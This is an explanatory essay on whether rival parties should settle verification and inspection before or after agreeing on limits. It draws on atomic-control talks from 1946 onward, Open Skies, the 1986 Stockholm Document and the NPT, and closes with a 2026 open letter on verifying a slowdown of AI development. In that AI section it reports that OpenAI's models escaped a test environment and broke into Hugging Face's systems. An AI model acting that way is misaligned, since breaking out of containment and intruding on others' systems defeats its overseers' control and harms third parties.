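# How parties that distrust each other agree on verification and inspection

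## What has to be agreed before anyone can inspect

When rivals agree to limit something dangerous, they usually also agree on how each will check the other's compliance. Governments have negotiated such arrangements for nuclear missiles, chemical weapons, tanks and troops, and researchers have begun to design them for artificial intelligence (AI). These arrangements are separate from the agreement's substantive terms, which set out what the parties ban, cap or promise to declare. Negotiators have argued since the 1940s over which of the two they must settle first.

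To see why checking matters, suppose two rival states, Arden and Belmar, each have a factory that builds 300 armed drones a year. The drones are expensive, and because both states build them at the same rate, neither gets ahead. A cap of 100 a year each would preserve the balance and save both governments a good deal of money. Suppose also that each government sincerely wants the cap and would rather have both sides keep it than cheat and get away with it.

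They may still fail to agree. Arden's government does not know what Belmar's government really wants. If Belmar secretly goes on building 300 drones a year while Arden builds 100, Arden will be 200 behind after one year and 600 behind after three, and it may find out only when the drones appear over the border. That would be worse for Arden than the current race. Belmar has the same worry about Arden. Each also knows that the other is worried, so even a government that does not want an advantage might build a secret reserve just in case.

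*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same difficulty for advanced AI. States may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do likewise, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. A cap that nobody can check may be worse than no cap, on the reasoning of an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). A government that wrongly believes a threat has gone is unlikely to develop other defences against it, and a party that knows nobody can catch it has a new reason to cheat.

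*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook for officials from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists among the benefits of verification that it detects cheating, deters it, and gives a party that is complying a regular, official way to show it. If Belmar is honest, it needs a way to prove it to Arden almost as much as Arden needs a way to find out. Checks can deter cheating without catching every violation, because a factory manager in Belmar who thinks inspectors might find the night shift has a reason not to run one. Governments therefore look for adequate verification, meaning good enough for them to accept the remaining risk of undetected cheating. How good that is depends on the stakes and on how the parties get along.

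Parties do not have to trust each other before they negotiate verification. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the experience of former negotiators, makes this point in response to governments that decline to open talks for lack of trust. It argues that parties verify because they lack trust, and that verification may later build it.

### Watching, judging and responding

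People often use "verification" for three different activities. Suppose one of Arden's satellites photographs 130 crates leaving Belmar's factory in a year when the cap is 100. Collecting the photographs is monitoring. Verification is using the information to judge whether Belmar is keeping the agreement. This takes judgment because some crates may hold spare parts, crop-spraying aircraft that the same factory builds for farmers, or drones without engines, which the agreement may or may not count. The third activity is choosing a response if Arden concludes that Belmar has cheated: it can ask for an explanation, protest in public, impose sanctions, go back to building 300 a year, or do nothing.

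The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes monitoring as the gathering of relevant data and verification as a judgement that political leaders make. UNIDIR's handbook uses "verification" for both, but the narrower sense is more useful here because different people do the two jobs. When a US president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department must supply a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence agencies will probably send Congress their own assessment of monitoring, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

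Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Analysis turns raw pictures and signals into an account of what the other side has been doing, and evaluation compares that account with the treaty text. Both steps require judgement. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, find that compliance assessments almost always depend on it, and that political considerations sometimes determine the result.

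Deciding how to respond to a violation is a separate problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats enforcement as its own component of an agreement, alongside others such as the conditions for withdrawal, and UNIDIR warns that credible evidence of a violation does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. So when an official calls a proposed cap unverifiable, the remedy depends on which difficulty the official means. Better satellites would help if Arden cannot see the crates, but they would do little if Arden and Belmar disagree about what counts as a drone, and nothing if Arden would not act on the evidence.

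### What each side can see without asking

Arden can learn a fair amount about the factory through unilateral monitoring, which doesn't require Belmar's help. Satellites photograph the yard and the railway siding, spies report what they hear, and analysts read trade figures and company accounts. Treaties call a state's own satellites and other remote sensors its "national technical means". UNIDIR notes that the phrase is also a euphemism for every source an intelligence service has, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it.

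Cooperative monitoring requires the consent of the party being monitored. Belmar might declare its output every month, give notice before it moves drones, accept a camera over the factory gate, or admit inspectors. An on-site inspection is a visit by inspectors to a place where the activity limited by the agreement is or might be happening.

The United States and Russia would run their satellites with or without a treaty, as Woolf points out, because they want the intelligence, whereas inspections exist only where a treaty provides for them. Arden therefore has its satellites before negotiations begin and must obtain everything else from Belmar. How much else it needs depends on what it wants to limit, since a missile silo is easier to watch from orbit than an indoor assembly line. Satellites are also poor at monitoring underground sites and small-scale work inside large building complexes,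 and a host can confine illicit activity to the night.

In practice, the two kinds of monitoring support each other. Parties have commonly promised not to hinder each other's satellites, for instance by deliberately hiding things. They can also agree to help each other see. Belmar, for example, could promise to park its finished drones in the open at an agreed hour, so that Arden could see more from above without sending an inspector into the country.

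### The items on the table

Suppose Belmar accepts in principle that inspectors may come. The negotiators must then work out many details, and each side has to consider them both as inspector and as inspected. According to UNIDIR, the usual rule is reciprocity. Each party wants the greatest possible access to the other, but can expect it only if it accepts the same in return. Arden's factory managers will have to accept whatever access Arden's diplomats demand for their own inspectors.

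Before any visit, the parties have to agree on definitions, such as whether a drone counts once it has wings or only when it has an engine and a weapon. Woolf places treaty language at the core of a verification regime because it defines what monitors look for, and Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early US–Soviet compliance complaints to vague or ambiguous wording. The parties also have to agree on whether the limit is a complete ban or a cap, since a single drone proves a violation of a ban, but verifying a cap requires inspectors to count the drones and be confident that they have counted them all.

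To give the count a starting point, each side declares a baseline inventory that lists how many drones it holds, their types and condition, and where it makes and stores them. Under some treaties the parties accept these figures as given, while under others they can dispute them or send inspectors at once to confirm them. A year later, inspectors can compare the stock with the baseline, allow for losses, and work out how many drones the factory has added. But a false baseline makes every later check unreliable. If Belmar leaves one assembly hall off its list, inspectors can correctly count 100 new drones in the other halls and still get the total wrong.

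That possibility causes much of the argument over which places inspectors may visit. Routine visits to declared sites test whether a declaration is correct, but they are a much weaker test of whether it is complete. To inspect the hall that Belmar left out of its declaration, Arden will want a right to challenge inspection, which one party demands because it suspects a violation at a particular place. UNIDIR considers this the most contentious type of inspection because the request itself implies an accusation. The agreement needs rules to keep the host from stalling and to keep the accuser from using the inspection to look for unrelated secrets or embarrass a rival. A treaty with many members also needs a rule on whether an inspection goes ahead unless a governing body votes to stop it, or only after that body votes in favour.

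How often inspectors visit and how much notice they give raise a similar conflict. With a month's warning Belmar could empty a hall, and with six hours it probably could not. But six hours also gives an honest host little time to put away secrets unrelated to drones, and frequent visits disrupt production. The parties can set a yearly quota of visits and let inspectors pick sites at random within it, which may deter cheating as well as a larger number of scheduled visits would. UNIDIR judges that "anytime, anywhere" inspection is rarely achieved or even desirable, if only because a team has to assemble, travel and arrange lodging.

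Negotiators must then decide what instruments the inspectors may use. According to Mayhew and colleagues, inspection protocols usually forbid whatever the text does not expressly allow. The host fears that a measuring device contains a hidden sensor, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged the reading. Sometimes a cruder instrument can address both fears, such as an x-ray machine sharp enough to identify a type of missile but too coarse to show its design. Tags can also save labour. If every permitted drone carries a tag that is hard to copy, inspectors can check the drones they come across instead of counting the whole fleet, and any drone without a tag is a violation.

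Inspectors may be nationals of the rival state or members of an international staff. The best-known international staff is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses safeguards (accounting, cameras, seals and inspections) to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, thought that rivals might find it easier to inspect each other than to agree on an impartial corps. Both kinds of inspector normally have something like diplomatic immunity, and the host can normally object to individual inspectors in advance, within a time limit to prevent delay.

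The parties also have to agree on who sees the results. Belmar may be willing to show its production figures to Arden but not to the public or its factory's competitors, so an agreement can restrict inspection reports to the parties. It can also provide for managed access, rules that let inspectors check one fact while the host shields unrelated secrets, for example by draping equipment or switching off computers during a visit. These measures ease the trade-off between transparency and security but do not remove it, because access good enough to prove compliance may also reveal things a rival can exploit. Mayhew and colleagues advise negotiators to sort information early into what they need to judge compliance, what would merely be useful, and what a state will never hand over, because a misunderstanding about this can deadlock the talks.

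Finally, the parties must agree on who judges compliance and how to respond to a suspected violation. In the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties, each government judged the other's compliance, and the two met in a joint commission to resolve complaints. If that failed, either could withdraw. Treaties with many members more often give a standing body some say in the judgment and provide for a series of steps, from private questions to an investigation to a report to the United Nations Security Council. Negotiators are often tempted to leave these clauses short on detail because it is uncomfortable to discuss how an agreement might fail before it has been made.

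### Which comes first

Arden and Belmar could settle the inspection arrangements before the cap, after it, or at the same time. If they bargained over both at once, Belmar might accept shorter notice in exchange for a higher cap. According to UNIDIR, parties normally negotiate verification as part of the whole treaty, and sometimes afterwards. When time runs short at the end of the talks, they may also postpone the details, which makes the treaty easier to sign but can put its implementation at risk.

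In these arguments, "first" can refer to the order in which negotiators settle the clauses or the order in which the parties act, and the two are easy to confuse. Arden might agree to the whole text in one sitting and still insist that inspectors be at work in Belmar's factory before Arden closes any of its own production lines. Mayhew and colleagues report that opinion at their workshop of diplomats and military experts leaned towards a mixed arrangement, with a general framework first and more specific verification over time.

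The order in which negotiators settle the limits and the checks matters because each affects the other. Logically the checks should fit the limits, but UNIDIR observes that the cost and intrusiveness of the checks sometimes lead negotiators to rethink the limits. If Arden and Belmar found that verifying a cap of 100 drones required inspectors in every hall, they might prefer to ban the drones, since a ban is nearly always easier to check. Negotiators who fix the cap first may find that neither side will accept the checks needed to verify it, while those who begin with the checks have to design them without knowing what the inspectors will be looking for.

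By 1962, the two sides had slogans that Finkelstein compared. The Western powers wanted no more disarmament than there was control, and the Soviet Union wanted no more control than there was disarmament. Four positions have emerged from that dispute and the experience since. Some would settle verification first, arguing that a promise nobody can check is worth little, so a state should secure its means of checking before it gives anything up. Others would settle the limits first, arguing that inspection without disarmament amounts to spying and that parties who have truly agreed on a goal will find a tolerable way to check it. A third group would avoid most of the argument by limiting only what each side can see for itself. The fourth position is that verification is rarely the real obstacle. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, returns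 to this suspicion throughout and describes complaints about verification as sometimes a convenient way to prevent agreement when a government does not want limits.

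## The case for settling verification first

Suppose Arden and Belmar sign the cap of 100 drones a year, and each promises to close two of its three assembly lines. Six months later, Arden discovers that Belmar has closed only one. Arden can renounce the agreement immediately, but it can't rebuild its own lines that fast, because it has sold the machine tools and the trained workers have found other jobs. Meanwhile, Belmar keeps producing. Those who would settle verification first start from this problem. If Arden had insisted on inspectors in Belmar's factory before closing anything, it would have found the extra line while all three of its own were still running.

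An unchecked promise also favours the less honest side. At the United Nations' *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), the American delegate, Hickerson, argued that banning atomic weapons without effective control would give an aggressor an initial military advantage.

Another argument for settling verification first is that inspection builds confidence. Arden may not learn from years of talks whether Belmar is honest, since a dishonest government would give the same assurances. Admitting inspectors is better evidence because a government with a hidden assembly line has more to lose by letting them in. Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, told the Soviet leaders that a working inspection system would do much to create the mutual confidence that disarmament needed.

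### The atomic plans of 1946

The most ambitious attempt to put controls first came when the United States had the only atomic bombs. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The US Secretary of State had just asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the controls that would protect the United States. The committee recruited five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity and dam-building agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

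Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began by looking for an inspection system that could enforce a ban on the bomb. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Producing fuel for atomic power stations involves much of the same work as producing atomic explosive, so if each state ran its own plants, inspectors would have to watch all of them at every stage. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs. The inspectors would have to read meters, question employees and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a dreary job, and pointed out that an inspector cannot search intelligently for a factory if he has never heard of the principle on which it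 works.

They proposed changing what inspectors had to look for. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce explosive material in dangerous quantities. Governments and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers. An inspector who found a diffusion plant that the Authority didn't run would not need to work out what its owners intended, because the plant itself would be a violation. Similarly, if only an international body could own drone factories in Arden and Belmar, any other drone factory there would be illegal, however few drones it made. The scheme was conceivable because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so the Authority could start by controlling the mines.

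This plan is a model for settling verification first, but its designers did not think negotiators could settle the checks separately. Acheson's committee decided at its first meeting that it could not consider controls apart from the plan they belonged to. The controls and the rest of the plan would go into one charter. The controls would start operating first, with the Authority taking charge of raw materials, then of industrial production, and only later of explosives.

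The United States would release its secrets on a similar schedule. It would first disclose the theory that other governments needed to judge the proposal. It would release most of the remaining science when the Authority was set up, and industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants. Last, it would disclose how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosure might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme. The committee left open when the United States would have to stop making bombs.

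Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to several presidents, presented the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed keeping the international Authority and giving it powers to license and inspect all atomic work it did not own or manage. Before the United States gave up its weapons, the parties would have to agree on an adequate control system, put it into effective operation, and establish punishments for violations. After that, bomb production would stop, the owners of existing bombs would dispose of them under the treaty, and the Authority would receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. The charter would specify the stages or how the parties would move from one to the next. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would take each step in reducing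 its stockpile only after the corresponding stage of control was working.

Baruch's largest change was his proposal to remove the veto on punishment for atomic violations. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if all five permanent members agreed, so the Soviet Union or the United States could veto its own punishment. Baruch argued that there would be too little time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. His demand follows from putting verification first. If Arden gives up its weapons because inspectors will warn it of cheating, it will want to know beforehand that somebody will act on the warning. But the demand made agreement harder. Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that Moscow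 found this clause especially distasteful, since it had joined the United Nations partly on condition of having the veto.

The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned before any such authority took control, and the plan had failed by early 1947. It is hard to know how much the order of the steps contributed to the failure. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but may not have thought an agreement possible or desirable. The first Soviet reactor started up less than a week before the commission voted on the plan.

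### Inspection without disarmament

Nine years after Baruch offered to eliminate the American arsenal if the Soviet Union accepted inspection, Eisenhower proposed inspection alone. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Each side could take as many pictures as it liked and carry them home to study. He said this would reduce the danger of surprise attack and would be only a beginning. The United States would reduce its armaments together with other states once an inspection system "is proved". The proposal became known as Open Skies.

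Moscow refused. Eisenhower's government may not have been counting on acceptance. *Open Skies*, an article on the proposal and its later revival, reports that Washington intended it partly as a test of whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. Many in the West concluded that Moscow had something to hide. But Nikita Khrushchev, by then the dominant Soviet leader, feared that the West might be tempted to attack if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was, according to his son in American Heritage's *Day We Shot Down U-2*. If he is right, the refusal was poor evidence of bad intentions, because a government may reject inspection to hide weakness as well as cheating.

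In March 1956 the United States proposed a smaller version, a test of aerial inspection over one strip of land in each country, 300 miles long and 100 miles wide, according to an official US chronology in the ICAAD document archive. The Soviet Union rejected that too. Papers Past's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks* describes the Soviet Union's own offer that November, which combined cuts in forces with aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the border between East and West in Europe. The two governments were by then discussing the same method of inspection, but they disagreed about where to use it and what should come with it.

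The Stockholm Document of September 1986 shows that inspection can sometimes precede reductions. The Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all the states of Europe, 35 in total, adopted it after more than two and a half years of talks. Governments promised to announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead, but did not have to give up any soldiers or tanks. The rule applied to land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and governments had to invite foreign observers if troops numbered 17,000 or more.

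A state that doubted whether another was keeping these promises could demand an inspection, and the other state could not refuse. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request. A team of up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and hosts could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. In August 1987 American officers used the procedure to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles that December, and the treaty cutting conventional forces in Europe followed in 1990.

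Moscow accepted the Stockholm inspections after refusing Open Skies partly because the inspectors were checking a promise to announce large military exercises. An unannounced exercise involving 20,000 troops would be a violation. Eisenhower's aircraft would have had no rule to check, so the Soviet government could reasonably ask what the photographs were for, other than choosing targets. The Stockholm inspections were also brief, limited in number and confined to Europe, including the western part of the Soviet Union, whereas Open Skies would have exposed all of both countries.

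A more modest design had been available in 1955. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, proposed at the same session as Eisenhower that teams appointed by military commanders inspect the forces on both sides of the line dividing Europe. His proposal came to nothing at the time, which is a reason not to give the design of the Stockholm inspections too much credit. Circumstances had also changed by 1986. American satellites had been photographing Soviet bases for a quarter of a century, so secrecy was worth less, and the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted arms agreements.

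### Tools before limits in AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that their abilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next day. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one count on the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

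In the open letter reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support work with other countries on the technical means and institutions that would let the world control the speed of automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They want governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports experts' view that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules, with a way to verify that a slowdown is really happening and that everyone is subject to it at the same time.

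The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Baruch wanted controls in operation before the United States gave up an advantage, whereas the letter's signatories want the means of control to exist before anyone needs them, because building them may take longer than a crisis allows. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that the world may never need to use this capacity but that it is urgent to start building it, since many experts find it plausible that AI could begin improving itself explosively within two years. The letter's argument for starting early seems stronger than Baruch's,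 because a government can sign a limit in a week if it has to but cannot invent, test and install reliable monitoring equipment in that time.

Putting the tools first also lets people who disagree about the limits cooperate. Micah Carroll, a signatory from OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signed as viemccoy opposed stopping at all. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as likely to kill everyone, criticised the letter for softening the danger and for wording that readers and signatories could understand differently. The more than a thousand signatures asking for a way to slow AI development are therefore weak evidence of how many signatories would agree on when to use it.

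Amodo, an engineering firm that makes verification equipment, makes the same case in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It argues for developing many kinds of verification now so that governments have a choice of rules later. Amodo has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about keeping options open doesn't depend on that interest.

### Who pays first, and who decides when the checks are good enough

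Belmar may see the proposal to let inspectors in first as a demand that it make the first concession. Arden keeps its whole arsenal while Belmar opens its factories, and if the deal then collapses, Belmar cannot make secret again what the inspectors saw. This weakens the argument from irreversibility, because revealing a secret is at least as hard to undo as closing an assembly line.

In 1946 the Soviet Union was in Belmar's position. The Authority's first job was to survey and control raw materials, which, as Goldschmidt points out, would have brought foreign personnel into the Soviet Union far earlier than the United States had to surrender its bombs. Soviet leaders were relying on the secrecy of their factory and base locations to protect them from American atomic attack. The Americans would also have had to share some scientific information early, but they had arranged to keep the safer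 position throughout. Soviet readers had a good reason to refuse, because the report's section on the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, assures American readers that if the plan broke down at any point, the United States would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

Advocates of verification first can reply that the order need not be so one-sided. Arden could close one line when the first inspectors arrive and a second when they have seen every hall, so that each side gives something at each stage. Another option is to keep the first concession small, as the Stockholm approach did. But the side that is ahead has little reason to offer either arrangement, since it loses less by waiting. That probably explains why the American governments of 1946 and 1955 found it so natural to put inspection first.

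The other worry is that a government which wants no agreement can keep asking for better checks, and can delay indefinitely if it decides for itself when it is satisfied. Czechoslovakia's delegate, Clementis, made this accusation at the 1949 UN debate. He called the complaint that Soviet control proposals were inadequate "obviously insincere", and said that the Western majority had carefully avoided any commitment on when or how it would prohibit the bomb. Hickerson's account of the American position lent the charge some support. He said an early American document meant only that a nation with the bomb need not destroy it until satisfied that no other nation could make one.

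The events of 1955 raise the same suspicion. According to a NATO commentary (1956), the Soviet Union accepted in May 1955 the troop levels that the West had proposed for the great powers in 1952. Two months later Eisenhower told the Geneva summit that inspection should have priority, and that many past disarmament proposals went further than inspection could guarantee. He also said that nobody had found a method that would ensure nuclear weapons were eliminated, which means that no inspection system could have met a standard of certainty.

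That doesn't prove bad faith, because hidden bombs really were hard to find. But Moscow also turned down the 1956 trial, which would have tested aerial inspection over a small part of each country, and that weakens the Soviet side of the argument. An honest government and a stalling one can make the same demand for better verification, so an outsider often can't tell from the demand alone which kind is making it.

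Negotiators can make stalling harder by writing down in advance what the inspectors must achieve, by what date, and who decides whether they have. Baruch's charter would have fixed the stages, and the later UN version of his plan had the Atomic Energy Commission declare when each stage gave way to the next. But nine of the Commission's eleven or twelve members leaned towards the Americans and only Poland supported the Soviet Union, so Moscow had little reason to accept its decisions.

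Waiting for a better system can also make verification harder. Goldschmidt puts the American stock at about half a dozen bombs in mid-1946 and two dozen in mid-1948, too few for the government to have kept a significant number hidden. By the 1980s the superpowers had tens of thousands, and he thought no inspectorate could check whether either had declared them all. In 1946 the Americans were holding out for a very demanding system when a simpler one might have been enough.

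"Pacing the Frontier" largely avoids the objection about making concessions first, because research on monitoring tools doesn't require a company to let a rival into its data centres. It is more exposed to the problem of the rising standard. The letter sets no test for when the tools are ready and names nobody to apply one, so a company could sincerely support it and still keep racing for years because the tools were not yet good enough. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws instead called on the companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

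The engineers have a practical reason to want some of the limits settled soon. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, since some tools can check several rules but others can check only one. A device that shows whether a set of chips is training a new model or only running a finished one would be little help if the eventual agreement restricted the uses of finished models.

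## The case for settling the limits first

Inspectors need to know what they are supposed to detect. They would visit factories to check a cap on drone production, but airfields to check a cap on drones stationed near a border. Negotiators who design inspections before choosing a limit have to prepare for every possible limit, and the easiest way to do that is to demand access to everything.

Belmar has good reason to refuse such a demand, because inspectors with no limit to check look like spies. SIPRI cites documentary evidence that Soviet suspicion of Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal had some basis. In 1955 the United States had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked a complete and accurate list of targets, which aerial photographs and blueprints would have helped to supply. The same documents show that senior American officials sincerely feared a Soviet surprise attack,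 so the flights could have served either to guard against an attack or to plan one. An agreed limit gives Belmar something in return for the photographs, though they remain just as useful for targeting. It also gives Belmar a reason to turn down irrelevant requests, since an inspector checking a cap on drones doesn't need to visit a submarine yard.

A commitment can also change what a government wants from inspection. Before the two sides agree on a cap, Belmar's generals see Arden's inspectors only as a nuisance. Once Belmar has promised to close two assembly lines, the generals will want to know whether Arden is closing its own, and they can probably find out only by accepting Arden's inspectors in return.

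Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, made a similar argument during the nuclear test ban talks of the late 1950s. He compared the negotiators to hunters quarrelling over which mothballs would best preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI sees some merit in this, since parties that have already agreed on valuable limits will want to find the best available way to preserve them. But an American delegate could have replied that he wanted to know whether any verification method worked before he pursued an agreement on limits.

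### Gromyko's ban

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a convention banning atomic weapons on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch presented the American plan. He quoted his draft at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Under the draft, states would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop producing and storing them. Within three months of the convention taking effect, they would destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, and within six months they would pass laws severely punishing violations. Measures to ensure everyone complied would follow.

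Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Goldschmidt considered the proposal equivalent to unilateral American disarmament and pointed out that leaving each state to punish its own violators was the opposite of international inspection. That July, Gromyko protested that critics had misunderstood him, because the Security Council could impose sanctions on a violator. But the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto there. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace.

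By 1948 Gromyko was describing inspection as essential, provided that it served a ban. He told the Security Council that control would be "meaningless and futile" if it did not first provide for prohibition. When opponents objected that a state might break the ban, he replied that one could say the same of any treaty. That is true, but secretly building an atomic bomb would do far more damage than secretly breaking most other treaties. His complaint about the American timetable was stronger. Baruch's plan had a detailed programme for inspecting sources of uranium, including those in the Soviet Union, but set no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel, and in 1946 the only such plants of industrial size were American.

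Soviet cables suggest that Moscow added inspection to its position partly because leaving it out was embarrassing. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of 12 October 1946 from Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation. He warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals because they left out international control, and suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved two days later.

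A government can respond to criticism and still mean what it says, so the cables do not prove the offer was insincere. But Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. If so, the sequence Gromyko proposed suited a government that intended to cheat. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union could have continued its secret programme until the parties agreed on inspections.

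### The votes and the deadlock

Baruch answered the proposal for a separate ban in a text of 5 December 1946, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow in his *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). Much of the process of making fuel is the same for power stations and bombs, so a convention that only outlawed bombs would leave states free to do most of the work of making them. Baruch wanted a single treaty to contain both the ban and the control system.

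Baruch insisted on a vote, and on 30 December the Commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. He resigned soon afterwards. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. In March 1947 the Council told the Commission to keep working.

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko presented a much fuller plan for inspection. An International Control Commission with its own international staff would periodically inspect uranium mines and atomic plants. Its inspectors could enter any of these sites, weigh and analyse materials, check the accounts, and investigate further if they suspected a violation. They could not stay permanently, because the Soviet delegation said continuous inspection would amount to management. Unlike the American plan, the Soviet plan left every plant under national control.

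Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris the next day that the chance of agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The main obstacle was that the Soviet Union still wanted the ban on atomic weapons signed and in force before the parties concluded the convention setting up the inspectorate. On 5 April 1948 the majority rejected the proposals by nine votes to two. A statement Goldschmidt helped write called the inspections inadequate and said it was "completely unrealistic" to expect a state to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that others could not make them.

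The Commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse and, according to the US chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*, voted nine to two to adjourn indefinitely. In June, Gromyko told the Security Council that his government had accepted two amendments, which let the control agency exist before inspections began and let inspections of mines and fuel plants start together. Neither changed the Soviet demand that the ban come first. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In January 1952 it proposed that the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but the two sides still could not agree, so the order of the steps was probably never the only obstacle.

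Goldschmidt later wondered whether he had helped destroy a unique opportunity. He did not think either government would have given up the bomb in 1948, but he thought serious talks on the Soviet plan might have led to a treaty before the hydrogen bomb, leaving two nuclear powers with small arsenals. That seems optimistic. He also suspected that Moscow felt safe offering such broad access because it knew the West would never accept the precondition.

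### Agreement in principle

Soviet negotiators kept asking for what they called an agreement in principle. The parties would first commit to a goal, such as eliminating a weapon, and then work out how to verify it. SIPRI compares this to choosing a destination before looking for a route, while the Americans wanted to find a passable road before deciding where to go.

Each side could use its preferred order to avoid a decision. SIPRI points out that the superpowers could have agreed in principle to invent an anti-gravity machine, which would have benefited both, and that American negotiators thought general and complete disarmament was about as realistic. Agreeing on a goal is useful only if it resolves some of the disagreements that would otherwise come up in talks on inspection.

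The United States and the Soviet Union signed a joint statement of principles for general and complete disarmament in 1961. Immediately afterwards, John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, that American support depended on how the parties interpreted the section on verification. The United States wanted to verify that the weapons each side kept did not exceed the agreed number. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union favoured strict control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments.

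In Belmar's case, this would mean letting Arden's inspectors watch 200 drones go into a crusher but not letting them count the drones still in the hangars. Arden would not know whether Belmar had 100 drones left or 500. But Belmar would worry that a full count would show Arden where to attack. The statement of principles had only postponed this dispute.

### Two treaties that began with a promise

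The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 postponed the details of inspection but set a deadline for negotiating them. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under agreements they would negotiate later. Those talks had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force in March 1970, and the agreements were to take effect within 18 months of the start of the talks.

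Between June 1970 and March 1971, an IAEA committee negotiated a model agreement. Each state would keep accounts of all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme and report them to the agency, whose inspectors would check the records and measure the material. To protect commercial secrets, the model limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points", the places in a plant where inspectors could best follow the flow of material.

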